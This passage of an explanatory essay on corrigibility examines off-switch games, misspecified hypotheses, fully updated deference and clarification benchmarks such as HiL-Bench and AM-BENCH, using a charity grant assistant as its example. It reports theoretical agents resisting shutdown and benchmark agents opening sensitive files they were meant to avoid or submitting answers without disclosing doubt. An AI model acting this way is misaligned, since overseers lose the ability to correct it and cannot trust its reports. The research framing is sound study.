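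The result depends on the human being good at deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also worked out a case where the human sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

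Here π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the value of the action, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when it is very uncertain and the human is discerning, but not when it is confident and the human is erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and later versions such as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) have the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the human's irrationality.

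The charity's director decides consistently but can't tell a good shortlist from a bad one by looking at it, and would approve either. The director therefore never overrules the assistant, so in the formula π(U) is 1 for every U, the slope π′ is zero, and Δ is zero, which means that proposing the shortlist gains nothing over sending the letters. This is the detection gap in the game's terms. An assistant can defer at every step and still expose none of its hidden errors. To gain anything, it has to ask a question whose answer depends on the truth, such as what the director meant by "promising".

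The problem is more complicated when the two players know different things, which is the case *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies. According to the summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025), it found that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. The grant assistant has read 400 applications and the director has read 20 paragraphs, so the assistant has some reason to discount the director's opinion of a particular applicant, but not the director's account of what the director meant.

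### What a question is worth

Suppose that asking costs 1, for the interruption and the delay, and settles the matter. The assistant is considering two readings, "strong record" with probability p and "no other funding" with probability 1 − p. If it acts on "strong record", it can expect

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

If it asks, it always ends up with the right shortlist, less the cost of the question, which is 9. So it should ask when 30p − 20 is less than 9, that is, when p is below 29/30, or about 96.7%. (If p is below 1/30 it can skip the question and act on "no other funding".) More generally, an assistant leaning towards one reading should ask when

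p < 1 − c / (G + L)

where c is the cost of asking, G the value of getting it right and L the loss from getting it wrong. If the question cost 5, the threshold would fall to 83%. If a wrong shortlist were merely useless, with a value of 0, it would be 90%.

With the charity's numbers, the assistant asks unless it is nearly certain. This would protect the director well if the assistant's probabilities could be trusted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't get much done. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also makes calibrated uncertainty a condition of the off-switch result, along with a human whose interventions are sensible enough to learn from.

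### A reading that was never on the list

In a second case, the assistant considers "strong record" and "original idea", at even odds, but not "no other funding", which is what the director means. It finds five past awards in the charity's files. All five went to small groups that the charity has supported for years and that have finished what they started, so each award fits "strong record" twice as well as "original idea". The odds double five times, to 32 to 1, so p is 32/33, or 97.0%.

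After four awards the assistant is 94% sure and would ask. After the fifth it is 97% sure, just over the threshold for acting without asking. It expects 9.09 from acting and 9 from asking, so it acts, and the charity gets −20. If the director had asked how sure it was, it would have answered 97%, which would have been honest and correctly calculated.

The calculation behind the 97% divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list. *From Anecdote to Evidence* (2021), a study of software developers' personalities, correctly notes in a footnote that when no hypothesis on the list is exactly true, such a figure is the probability that a hypothesis is the best of those considered. "Strong record" probably is better than "original idea", but the director needed to know whether that hypothesis was right.

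The five awards were good evidence for the true reading, "no other funding". Suppose each award fits that reading twice as well as it fits "strong record". If all three readings had been on the assistant's list with equal starting odds, the awards would have changed the odds to 1,024 to 32 to 1, making the assistant 97% sure of "no other funding". It would have acted without asking and been right, but its stated confidence would not distinguish this case from the other one.

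More evidence doesn't usually help an assistant whose model leaves out the truth. When the model includes the truth, the assistant's estimate approaches it as more data comes in. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, which is about models of heart and nerve cells, explains that the estimate usually still converges when the model is misspecified, but it can't converge on a truth the model doesn't contain. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* describes a test in which researchers removed the right model from a list, then tried to infer which of the others had produced a wiring diagram of brain cells. The probability concentrated on one or two models that resembled the missing one, so there was no even spread to warn that the right model was absent. The models that ended up with no probability were nearly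 all far from the truth. So the grant assistant may be right to have dropped "original idea", even though it is wrong about what is left.

Ordinary ambiguity is much safer than a missing reading because it leaves the assistant in doubt. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that after a choice that would be optimal under either of two goals, the machine remains less than certain of the true goal, even if the human is perfectly rational. Designers may find that frustrating, but the remaining doubt prompts the assistant to ask a question, whereas an assistant that never considered the intended reading has no such doubt and doesn't ask.

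Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated robots whose list of things the human might care about was too short or too long. At each step the human gives an order, and the robot infers the human's preferences from the orders so far and takes the action it estimates is best, even if the human ordered something else. With a correct model, this works better than blind obedience because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. A robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant extras was more obedient than it would have been with the true model, but still ended up doing as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to err on the side of too many considerations.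 For the charity, including "no other funding" when it doesn't matter might lead to a few unnecessary questions, while leaving it out when it does matter would ruin the round.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a small chance of a programming error can undo the off-switch result. In one game, the machine is properly uncertain whether a parameter of the human's preferences is 0 or 1. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be in the formula that uses the parameter, and the machine assigns no probability to this error. When the sign is wrong and the parameter is 1, which happens in 5% of games, the machine takes an action with a payoff of −50 for the human. It does so whatever the human orders, including shutdown, because its formula rates the action as good for either value of the parameter. Those cases contribute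 −2.5 to the average payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative and the human would do better not to play.

Making the machine automatically obey shutdown orders fixed this game, until Carey gave it a way to avoid reaching the point where it could receive one. Carey argues that deference based on uncertainty works only for a system "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter". The machine in the game had the right kind of uncertainty about the wrong thing, as does the grant assistant when it hesitates between records and originality.

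### Keeping 5% back

An obvious fix is to reserve some probability for "none of these". If the assistant always reserves 5%, p can't exceed 0.95, so acting is worth at most 8.5. Asking is worth 9, so the assistant asks every time, and the director gets a chance to correct it.

The assistant also asks in every case where it is right. A charity with 50 years of consistent awards would prompt the same question as one founded last week, and so would every other request with similar stakes. Each question uses up some of the director's patience, which the example counts as a loss of only 1. A smaller reserve doesn't remove the problem. The assistant never acts unless the reserve is below 1/30. If the reserve is fixed at 2%, the assistant needs seven awards instead of five to cross the threshold, and then it makes the same mistake.

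*Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017) points out in a footnote that setting belief aside for unlisted possibilities doesn't create a new option. So the assistant has a reason to ask but can't name the missing reading, and the wording of its question matters a lot. If it asks "Did you mean a strong record or an original idea?", a busy director may just pick the closer one. Asking "What would make an application promising to you?" lets the director give an answer the assistant hasn't thought of.

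The reserve is useful only if it grows and shrinks with the evidence, so "none of these" has to predict something. The simplest version treats each choice as a coin toss. Suppose the assistant shows the director three pairs of applications, and in each pair one applicant is better on both record and originality. Both listed readings predict that the director will prefer the better applicant, with, say, a 10% chance of a slip each time. If the director picks the other applicant all three times, the reserve rises from 5% to 87%, and the assistant should ask the director why. If the director picks the better applicant all three times, the reserve falls below 1%.

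### Noticing that nothing fits

The main reply to the problem of misspecified models is that a machine can detect when none of its hypotheses explains what a person is doing, and that calculation is a small example. Milli and colleagues proposed an early form. Their robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, while checking whether its model can explain each one. Suppose the director has three applicants, one weak on both record and originality, one middling on both and one strong on both. If the director picks the middling one, no way of weighting the two qualities explains the choice. The director may have slipped, but if this keeps happening, the robot's list of qualities is probably missing something. When too many orders are unexplained, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots that were missing features and did not harm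 those that weren't.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed the idea further and tested it with people. Such systems usually assume that a person's actions roughly follow their preferences, with a fixed amount of noise. A number β sets how closely, from 0 for someone acting at random to infinity for someone acting perfectly. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β together with the preferences. If a person's movements look almost random under every hypothesis the robot has about their preferences, β is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Since people don't usually act at random, the person more likely cares about something the robot doesn't know about.

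Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The robot could represent three goals: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, the robot identified that goal with high confidence in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When the researchers asked them to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no way to represent, it correctly had low confidence in every hypothesis.

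In a later study, 12 participants corrected the robot arm by pushing it while it worked. When a correction concerned something the robot couldn't represent, a standard robot took it to be about something it could, and learned something false. The robot that estimated β mostly avoided this, and did no worse on ordinary corrections. Participants noticed that it made fewer unwanted changes. They didn't rate it any better at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense, because it had only learned to ignore corrections it couldn't interpret. In the charity's case, the equivalent would be an assistant that discards the director's puzzling choices and carries on. Bobu and colleagues suggest that response for some settings and asking for clarification in others, but only the second would help the director.

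### When the wrong reading fits

The signal of uncertainty can be missing for several reasons. Bobu and colleagues found one by changing where people started the movement. Some of the paths that kept the coffee away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop. When the robot was given one of these paths, it concluded with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. The charity's files have the same defect. The groups that nobody else would fund have been finishing projects with the charity's money for years, so "strong record" also explains the awards quite well.

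Other demonstrations in that experiment went close to the laptop, and when the robot considered all 12 together its confidence dropped. This is how the method should work, because a wrong hypothesis that fits one example is less likely to fit a dozen varied ones. But Bobu and colleagues say that ruling out wrong hypotheses gets harder as the set of hypotheses gets richer, because there may always be one that explains whatever the person just did. This conflicts with the advice from Milli and colleagues to include more considerations. A longer list is less likely to omit the truth, but if it does, the machine needs more evidence to detect the omission.

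Carey describes a case where no amount of evidence would reveal the machine's error. A human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the machine's software treats the two as the same action, so its predictions of what the human will do are always correct. The machine passes the test that Milli and colleagues proposed, takes over, and does the worse action forever. Suppose the charity's applications come to the assistant as summaries that leave out other sources of funding. Two applicants with equal records and equally original ideas then look identical to the assistant. If the director always picks the one who has no other funding, the assistant learns only that its prediction was correct.

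Finally, the person has to react. The people in these experiments had a hand on the robot's arm and a clear idea of what it was doing wrong. The director is pleased with the shortlist, so doesn't make the corrections that would reveal the error. A detector that relies on puzzling corrections will work best on errors people would have caught anyway. To find the others, the assistant has to look for evidence itself, in old files or by asking the director to make some choices.

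The assistant can safely shrink the probability it reserves for "none of these" only if a wrong reading would probably have failed the test. Three predictable answers took that probability below 1%. But if need and record point to different applicants in only one pair in ten, the director's answers to three pairs will all agree with "strong record" about 73% of the time even though that reading is wrong. The assistant can't design pairs to test a reading it hasn't thought of, but it can make them as varied as possible and include some of the 380 applicants it rejected, where the director is most likely to be surprised.

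A cautious assistant would also let the reserve shrink only for cases like those it has already asked about. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) presents an agent based on the assumption that an action is probably safe if a human mentor said it was safe in a similar situation. The agent uses that similarity to decide when to ask for help. Under this rule, the director's answer about this spring's grants would cover next spring's grants but not a new emergency fund. The rule's weakness is its measure of similarity. If the measure ignores other funding, the assistant treats two applicants with the same record as similar even when their other funding differs, and it repeats an error from one case in the other with the mentor's apparent approval.

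Stakes should also affect when an assistant asks. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) hands control to a mentor more often the more it thinks the mentor might gain by taking over. An assistant like that could stop asking about the layout of the award letters fairly soon but keep asking about the 380 rejections for years. For statistical models, *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, on the rules for drug trials, recommends checking whether a model reproduces the patterns in the data, trying other models, and testing the conclusions against independent sources. The charity's founding documents and the deputy who knows the regular applicants by name are both independent sources, and either could expose the error without the director having to notice something odd.

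### What behavior can't settle

All these methods assume some connection between what people do and what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behavior alone can't establish this connection. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

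The director's past awards could come from someone who wants strong records and chooses well, or equally from someone who wants to help groups with no other funding but is swayed by tidy accounts. They could even come from someone who wants to fund the worst applicants and reliably fails. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

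Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, fails too. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and just acts this way, or one whose only desire is to do exactly what they do. Reversing both the wants and the planner, so that the person seeks the opposite of everything and always gets it wrong, produces an explanation about as simple as the original. They also argue, though they don't prove, that any sensible account of a human being is more complicated than these. Ruling out the absurd explanations requires "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

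Asking doesn't solve the problem, because an answer is also behavior that the assistant has to interpret. Someone who answers "yes" to "Is past record a reasonable basis?" may be expressing a preference, being polite, or trying to finish work for the day. A language model has learned many human assumptions from its training text, so it is unlikely to conclude that the director hates the charity. The practical danger is that it makes a subtler mistake, such as assuming that every past award was a considered choice. It would then mistake the director's habits for preferences, and more data about those habits would only make it more confident.

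### When there is nothing left to learn

Critics of assistance games also raise the *problem of fully updated deference*. Its main statement is *updated deference*, a page originally from the AI safety wiki Arbital. A machine in an assistance game defers because the human knows something it doesn't, so it may do even better by learning everything it can from the human and then acting alone. Once it has finished learning, it has no reason left to defer, and if it has learned the wrong thing, its earlier uncertainty is no protection. A capable machine might also foresee this and resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

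*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell replied that the argument applies only if the machine is certain of something badly wrong, which could only happen if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. He said a machine with reasonable starting beliefs would keep asking permission and observing. Even if the possibilities it considered included only something very close to the truth, a human might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

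Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when it expects further evidence not to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the machine aiming at something far from what humans value. The post's author didn't take a side but said the disagreement depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct.

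The grant assistant example supports Yudkowsky's point about when learning stops. At 32/33 confidence, the assistant acts despite its remaining 3% doubt because it expects a question to gain it 30 × 1/33, or about 0.91, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking. Whether Russell's near miss is good enough depends on the case. If the missing criterion were a slightly different definition of a strong record, the two shortlists might share 19 names and the director would lose very little. Shortlists based on "strong record" and "no other funding" might share only three names.

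One response is to stop basing the machine's deference on its uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small fixed set of objectives for the machine and proves that they guarantee corrigibility in a one-round version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* describes this as a ranked set of priorities that doesn't require the machine to be unsure what people want. Such a machine wouldn't stop deferring as it grew more confident, which answers much of the objection. It changes less for the charity, because it protects the director's power to stop the machine, and the director sees no reason to use that power.

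The grant assistant isn't trying to resist correction, so its wrong model is much easier to fix than the one Yudkowsky fears, provided somebody speaks up. Even then, a strict Bayesian machine with two readings could treat "I meant people nobody else will fund" only as evidence for "strong record" or "original idea". A language model isn't limited to a designer's list and would understand the sentence immediately. If anyone suggested that "promising" might mean "unlikely to get money elsewhere", it would probably agree that this was possible. For such an assistant, a missing reading is usually one it could have produced but didn't, which is a much smaller defect than a robot's inability to represent the distance between a coffee cup and a person. But the threshold of 29/30 can only prompt a question about readings the assistant has considered.

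## How often do current assistants notice that they have not been told enough?

Researchers can measure how often a language model notices, without being prompted, that its instructions are incomplete or unclear. They take a task with complete instructions, remove something the model needs or make it vague, and give the model a way to ask about it. Because they know what they changed, they can count the gaps the model never asks about, which the charity director can't do.

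### Planted gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI built a test of this kind, described in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026). It has 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks, in which the agent turns a question in English into a database query. Annotators planted three to five gaps in the instructions for each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't say how quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, which different people would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

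The agent can question a simulated human, a second language model that has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given all the answers. Because of these filters, an agent that fails a task likely does so because it didn't ask.

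Recall here is the share of planted gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. Both are close to the recall and precision of flags, because an agent that doesn't ask about a gap will almost always fill it wrongly. The main score, Ask-F1, combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, only four of which address a gap, each a different one. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

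Trinh and colleagues first tested four models, counting a task as passed if at least one of three attempts was correct. On the database tasks, the models did well with full information and badly when they had to decide what to ask.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
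| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps but still failed most of the tasks, because a correct query needs every gap filled and the average database task has four. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, would find all four in 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be about 36%, which is close to Claude's actual pass rate.

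The models did worse on the programming tasks. They passed 67% to 85% with full information but at most 9% when they had to ask for what was missing, and none asked about more than 36% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill these gaps with the usual choice because they have learned so much about ordinary engineering practice. Database tasks depend more on an organization's own definitions, which are easier to recognize as missing. "Promising" has a usual meaning too, so the director's request is probably more like the programming tasks.

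### The newest models

Newer models score much higher than all four. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the live ranking for this test, Muse Wonder scored 79.7% in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. These scores appear to be pass rates over all 300 tasks, again with three attempts at each. Some older models score higher in the ranking than in the original paper (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% instead of 24%), so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is much larger than this difference.

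Since models almost never pass these tasks without asking, Muse Wonder must have asked about every gap in at least one attempt at roughly three-quarters of them. But a user normally gets only one attempt. If attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, an agent that passed 41% of the time would pass 80% of tasks within three attempts. Muse Wonder's pass rate on a single attempt is probably higher than 41%, because some tasks are easier than others, but it may be well below 80%.

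The agents' instructions also told them that a knowledgeable human was available and that they should ask about anything they couldn't find out for themselves. Developers can train on 200 of the 300 tasks because those are public, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of work.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a log of 3,051 things its fictional owner had done. Its 130 tasks omit some details that the agent can infer from the log and others, in 76 of the tasks, that only the owner can supply. If the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask about the time and the number of people. Recall is the share of these must-ask details that the agent requests. Precision is the share of its requests that obtain a new must-ask detail, so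 asking which restaurant lowers precision.

The seven models had recall between 10.6% and 44.2% and precision between 60% and 77%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything the owner wanted right in only 47.7% of tasks. It scores 57% in the Scale Labs ranking. Anthropic has since replaced it with Claude Opus 5.5, which scores only two points higher.

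### Asking before starting and asking on the way

An assistant that asks all its questions before it begins would save the user from interruptions later, but it would probably miss many of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues tested a version of this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the simulated human but no access to the database or the notes that came with it. Recall fell from 61% to 11%. It fell least for contradictions, where both halves are often in the request itself. The other gaps mostly become visible during the work. For example, the agent may not notice that "quick" needs a definition until it opens the table of pit stops and has to choose a cutoff.

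Ning and colleagues got the opposite result when they added a phase in which the agent reads the request and the owner's log, lists what it can't resolve and asks about it before acting. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and the share of tasks it completed correctly rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. The results probably differ because different kinds of information were missing. Anyone who has booked a table knows that the restaurant will want a time and a number of people, so an agent can notice that one is missing by thinking about the request, without opening an app.

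The instruction to ask made Sonnet ask more without making it much better at choosing what to ask, and its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. For every 100 must-ask details, it had been obtaining about 26 and making 17 unneeded requests. With the new phase, it obtained 85 and made 115 unneeded requests. The extra questions may be worthwhile for a flight booking but not for a grocery order.

The grant request falls between these cases. An assistant could wonder what "promising" meant before it opened any applications, just as it might wonder about the size of a restaurant party. But the other reading is much easier to think of after looking at the charity's old award letters, and an assistant that had already asked its questions might not ask again.

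### Agents ask when they are stuck

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of omission. It has 48 tasks, each in seven versions. One version gives full instructions, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context includes details such as which data source to use, and constraints are limits on the agent, such as files it shouldn't open. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that feeds a model information and runs its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They counted the runs in which an agent asked at least one question, though nobody answered the questions.

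| What was wrong with the instructions | Runs with a question when it was ambiguous | Runs with a question when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

A missing goal hinders an agent because it has trouble deciding what to produce, but a missing constraint doesn't. With constraints missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with full instructions, and none of those runs respected all the limits in the full version. That result is partly unfair to the agents, since they can't be expected to obey a rule nobody gave them. How often they asked is better evidence, because they could at least have checked what they were allowed to open.

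In one task, the agent has to write a report from a website's access log. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the same report, byte for byte, in all 12 runs across two harnesses and two versions of the instructions. In several of those runs, it also opened sensitive material it was supposed to leave alone. Nobody could detect this error by checking the report, and the agent asked no questions in any of the runs.

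Ning and colleagues saw a similar pattern in agents that operate phone apps. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the owner's preferred option was unavailable, but when nothing blocked the task, they often went ahead without asking. One agent, told to book a round trip but given no dates, booked the dates the app had filled in and never treated them as something the owner might care about. Ning and colleagues call this a "silent default". In a "silent guess", by contrast, the agent recognizes that a detail is open and picks a value without asking.

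More information about the owner didn't help with this. As Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B more of the activity log, it made fewer unneeded requests, but its recall also fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Past awards caused a similar problem for the grant assistant, because each one increased its confidence in the interpretation it already had.

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause, and found that each developer's models had a characteristic way of failing. OpenAI's two models mostly acted on confident wrong beliefs. In the database tasks, such beliefs accounted for between 76% and 88% of their reasoning failures when they had no one to ask. Giving them a human to consult barely changed the pattern, because they rarely noticed that anything was missing. When GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges in one task, it dropped the word "mentorship",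 searched for badges of any kind and didn't notice that it had changed the request.

Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, without reporting its doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked nearly seven questions per task about the databases, but many were too broad or aimed at the wrong thing. Of the three kinds of failure, a confident wrong belief is the worst for the director, because the assistant then has no doubt to report.

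How often an agent asks questions depends on both the model and the harness, the software that runs it. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the same five models asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models. A charity could therefore get more or fewer questions from the same assistant by changing the software it uses to run it.

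### Confidently wrong and honestly uncertain

Counting questions doesn't reveal whether a silent agent had any doubts. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, looked for these directly. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is what the user wants.)

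In a Stanford study, a simulated user opens with a vague request such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the target is a toy excavator truck. The model can ask questions for up to 15 turns before it commits to a task. After each turn, the researchers have it rank 15 candidates, one of them correct, in a separate conversation. The model succeeds if it ranks the correct one first when it commits. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time.

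On average, the 14 models succeeded 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work such as drafting a property offer, and 32% in command-line tasks. When the user's opening request was concrete, success rose to 88% in professional work and 78% in command-line tasks. It rose only to 28% in shopping, where the other options were similar products from the same search.

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people take the assistant's place, and they identified the right product 48% of the time. Their test used five products and concrete requests, which made it easier than the one that produced the models' 22%. The fair comparison is with the models' results on the same five products, where the median was about 25% and the best was 36.9%. However, the people did worse than every model on a softer measure that gives credit for near misses and takes off a little for long conversations. They put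 the right product first more often, but when they missed, they seem to have missed by more.

A follow-up gives clearer evidence that the people were better at asking questions. When the models guessed from the people's conversations, their median success almost doubled, from 25% to 49.5%. The models could draw the right conclusion from good answers but hadn't asked the questions needed to get those answers.

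For five of the models, Dai and colleagues could also measure how the model spread its probability over the 15 candidates. They counted a run as confident if the probability was more concentrated than in the median run, and as uncertain otherwise. A wrong choice is "confidently wrong" in a confident run and "honestly uncertain" in an uncertain one. The table gives both as shares of all runs that began with a vague request, with confidently wrong first.

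| Model | Shopping | Professional work | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 34% / 58% | 16% / 75% | 17% / 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36% / 53% | 48% / 34% | 48% / 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% / 44% | 32% / 46% | 31% / 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% / 48% | 7% / 67% | 5% / 70% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43% / 31% | 17% / 44% | 18% / 43% |

"Honestly" is a generous word here, because in both cases the model committed to a wrong task and the user saw only that choice. The researchers measured its uncertainty in a separate conversation. An uncertain model could at least disclose its doubt, but GPT-5.4 was confident about 41% of the time when it got a professional task wrong. By this measure, a rule requiring it to report all its doubts would not flag those errors.

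The two Qwen models fit the earlier suggestion that a better assistant might make fewer errors but doubt a smaller share of them. In professional work, the large model was wrong in 61% of runs and the small one in 75%, but the large model was confident in 28% of its wrong answers, compared with 10% for the small one. This pattern may not be general, because among the three GPT-5.4 models, the middle-sized one was most often confidently wrong.

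The models in the Stanford study have since been superseded, and Dai and colleagues ran them with step-by-step reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so today's assistants would very likely identify more of the tasks. It is harder to say whether they would be confident in the errors they still made.

### How often Claude stops to ask in real use

Experiments deliberately leave out information and provide someone to answer the assistant's questions, which real users often don't do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

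When Claude stopped itself, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request only 13% of the time. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect test results or other diagnostic information (21%). When people interrupted Claude, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Somebody had noticed those mistakes or omissions, so they lie outside the detection gap.

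Anthropic takes Claude's tendency to ask more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that product features may affect the numbers. The tendency is weak evidence because harder tasks probably contain more gaps. If a complex task has five times as many gaps as a simple one and Claude asks twice as often, it asks about a smaller share of the gaps in the complex task. The real ratio is unknown because the tasks were not built with a known number of gaps. Later models may also behave differently.

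### Training agents to ask

Both Trinh and colleagues and the Stanford group found that training helps. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding its questions. It earned 0.3 for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated, and at the end it earned a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. Leaving the bonus aside, a question pays on average if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap:

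0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.25

The bonus further lowers the threshold for asking, so the choice of numbers determines how freely the agent asks, as the costs did in the grant example. After training on 120 tasks, the model had better recall and precision on 30 tasks it hadn't seen, and it passed more of them. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that asking well is a general skill, although both kinds of task came from the same team and used the same simulated human.

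Dai and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on shopping conversations, both by having it imitate good conversations and by rewarding it for ranking the right product highly. The reward worked better, raising the share of right choices from 15.2% to 23.6%. The errors changed more, with confidently wrong runs falling from 53.0% to 18.8% and honestly uncertain ones rising from 32.0% to 57.5%. (These shares don't match the earlier table, probably because the dividing line depends on which runs the researchers pool.) Most of the confident errors therefore became uncertain errors rather than right choices. This is a modest improvement for shoppers, but it could help disclosure a lot because the trained model has uncertainty to report in far more runs.

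Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other companies to do the same.

### Every planted gap has a known answer

To score an agent, researchers need to know what it should have found out. Trinh and colleagues accepted a gap only if it had a single, unambiguous answer, which they wrote down in advance. The owner of the simulated phone always knows how many people are coming to dinner. The Stanford shopper's wishes start out vague but move towards a product the researchers had already chosen. When Dai and colleagues compared their simulated shoppers with real ones, the real shoppers were describing things they had already bought.

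Real users' wishes are less settled. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who revealed details gradually, changed some of them and switched between related tasks. With these users, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Even these simulated users ended up with a fixed request that had a correct answer.

The tests also include only gaps that somebody thought of. To write the question about quick pit stops, an annotator had to notice that "quick" could mean several things, and the reviewers had to agree. Assistants learned language from people like the annotators, so they are likely to miss the readings that no annotator considered. They may therefore notice a larger share of the planted gaps than of the gaps that matter most to the director. The tests also give every gap equal weight, whether or not the user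 would have caught the resulting mistake.

There is also no list that contains the director's answer, and the director may never have put the charity's criterion into words. Even if an assistant rightly asks what makes an application promising, the director might at first offer only a guess, such as "a good track record".

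## Does an assistant's stated confidence track whether it is right?

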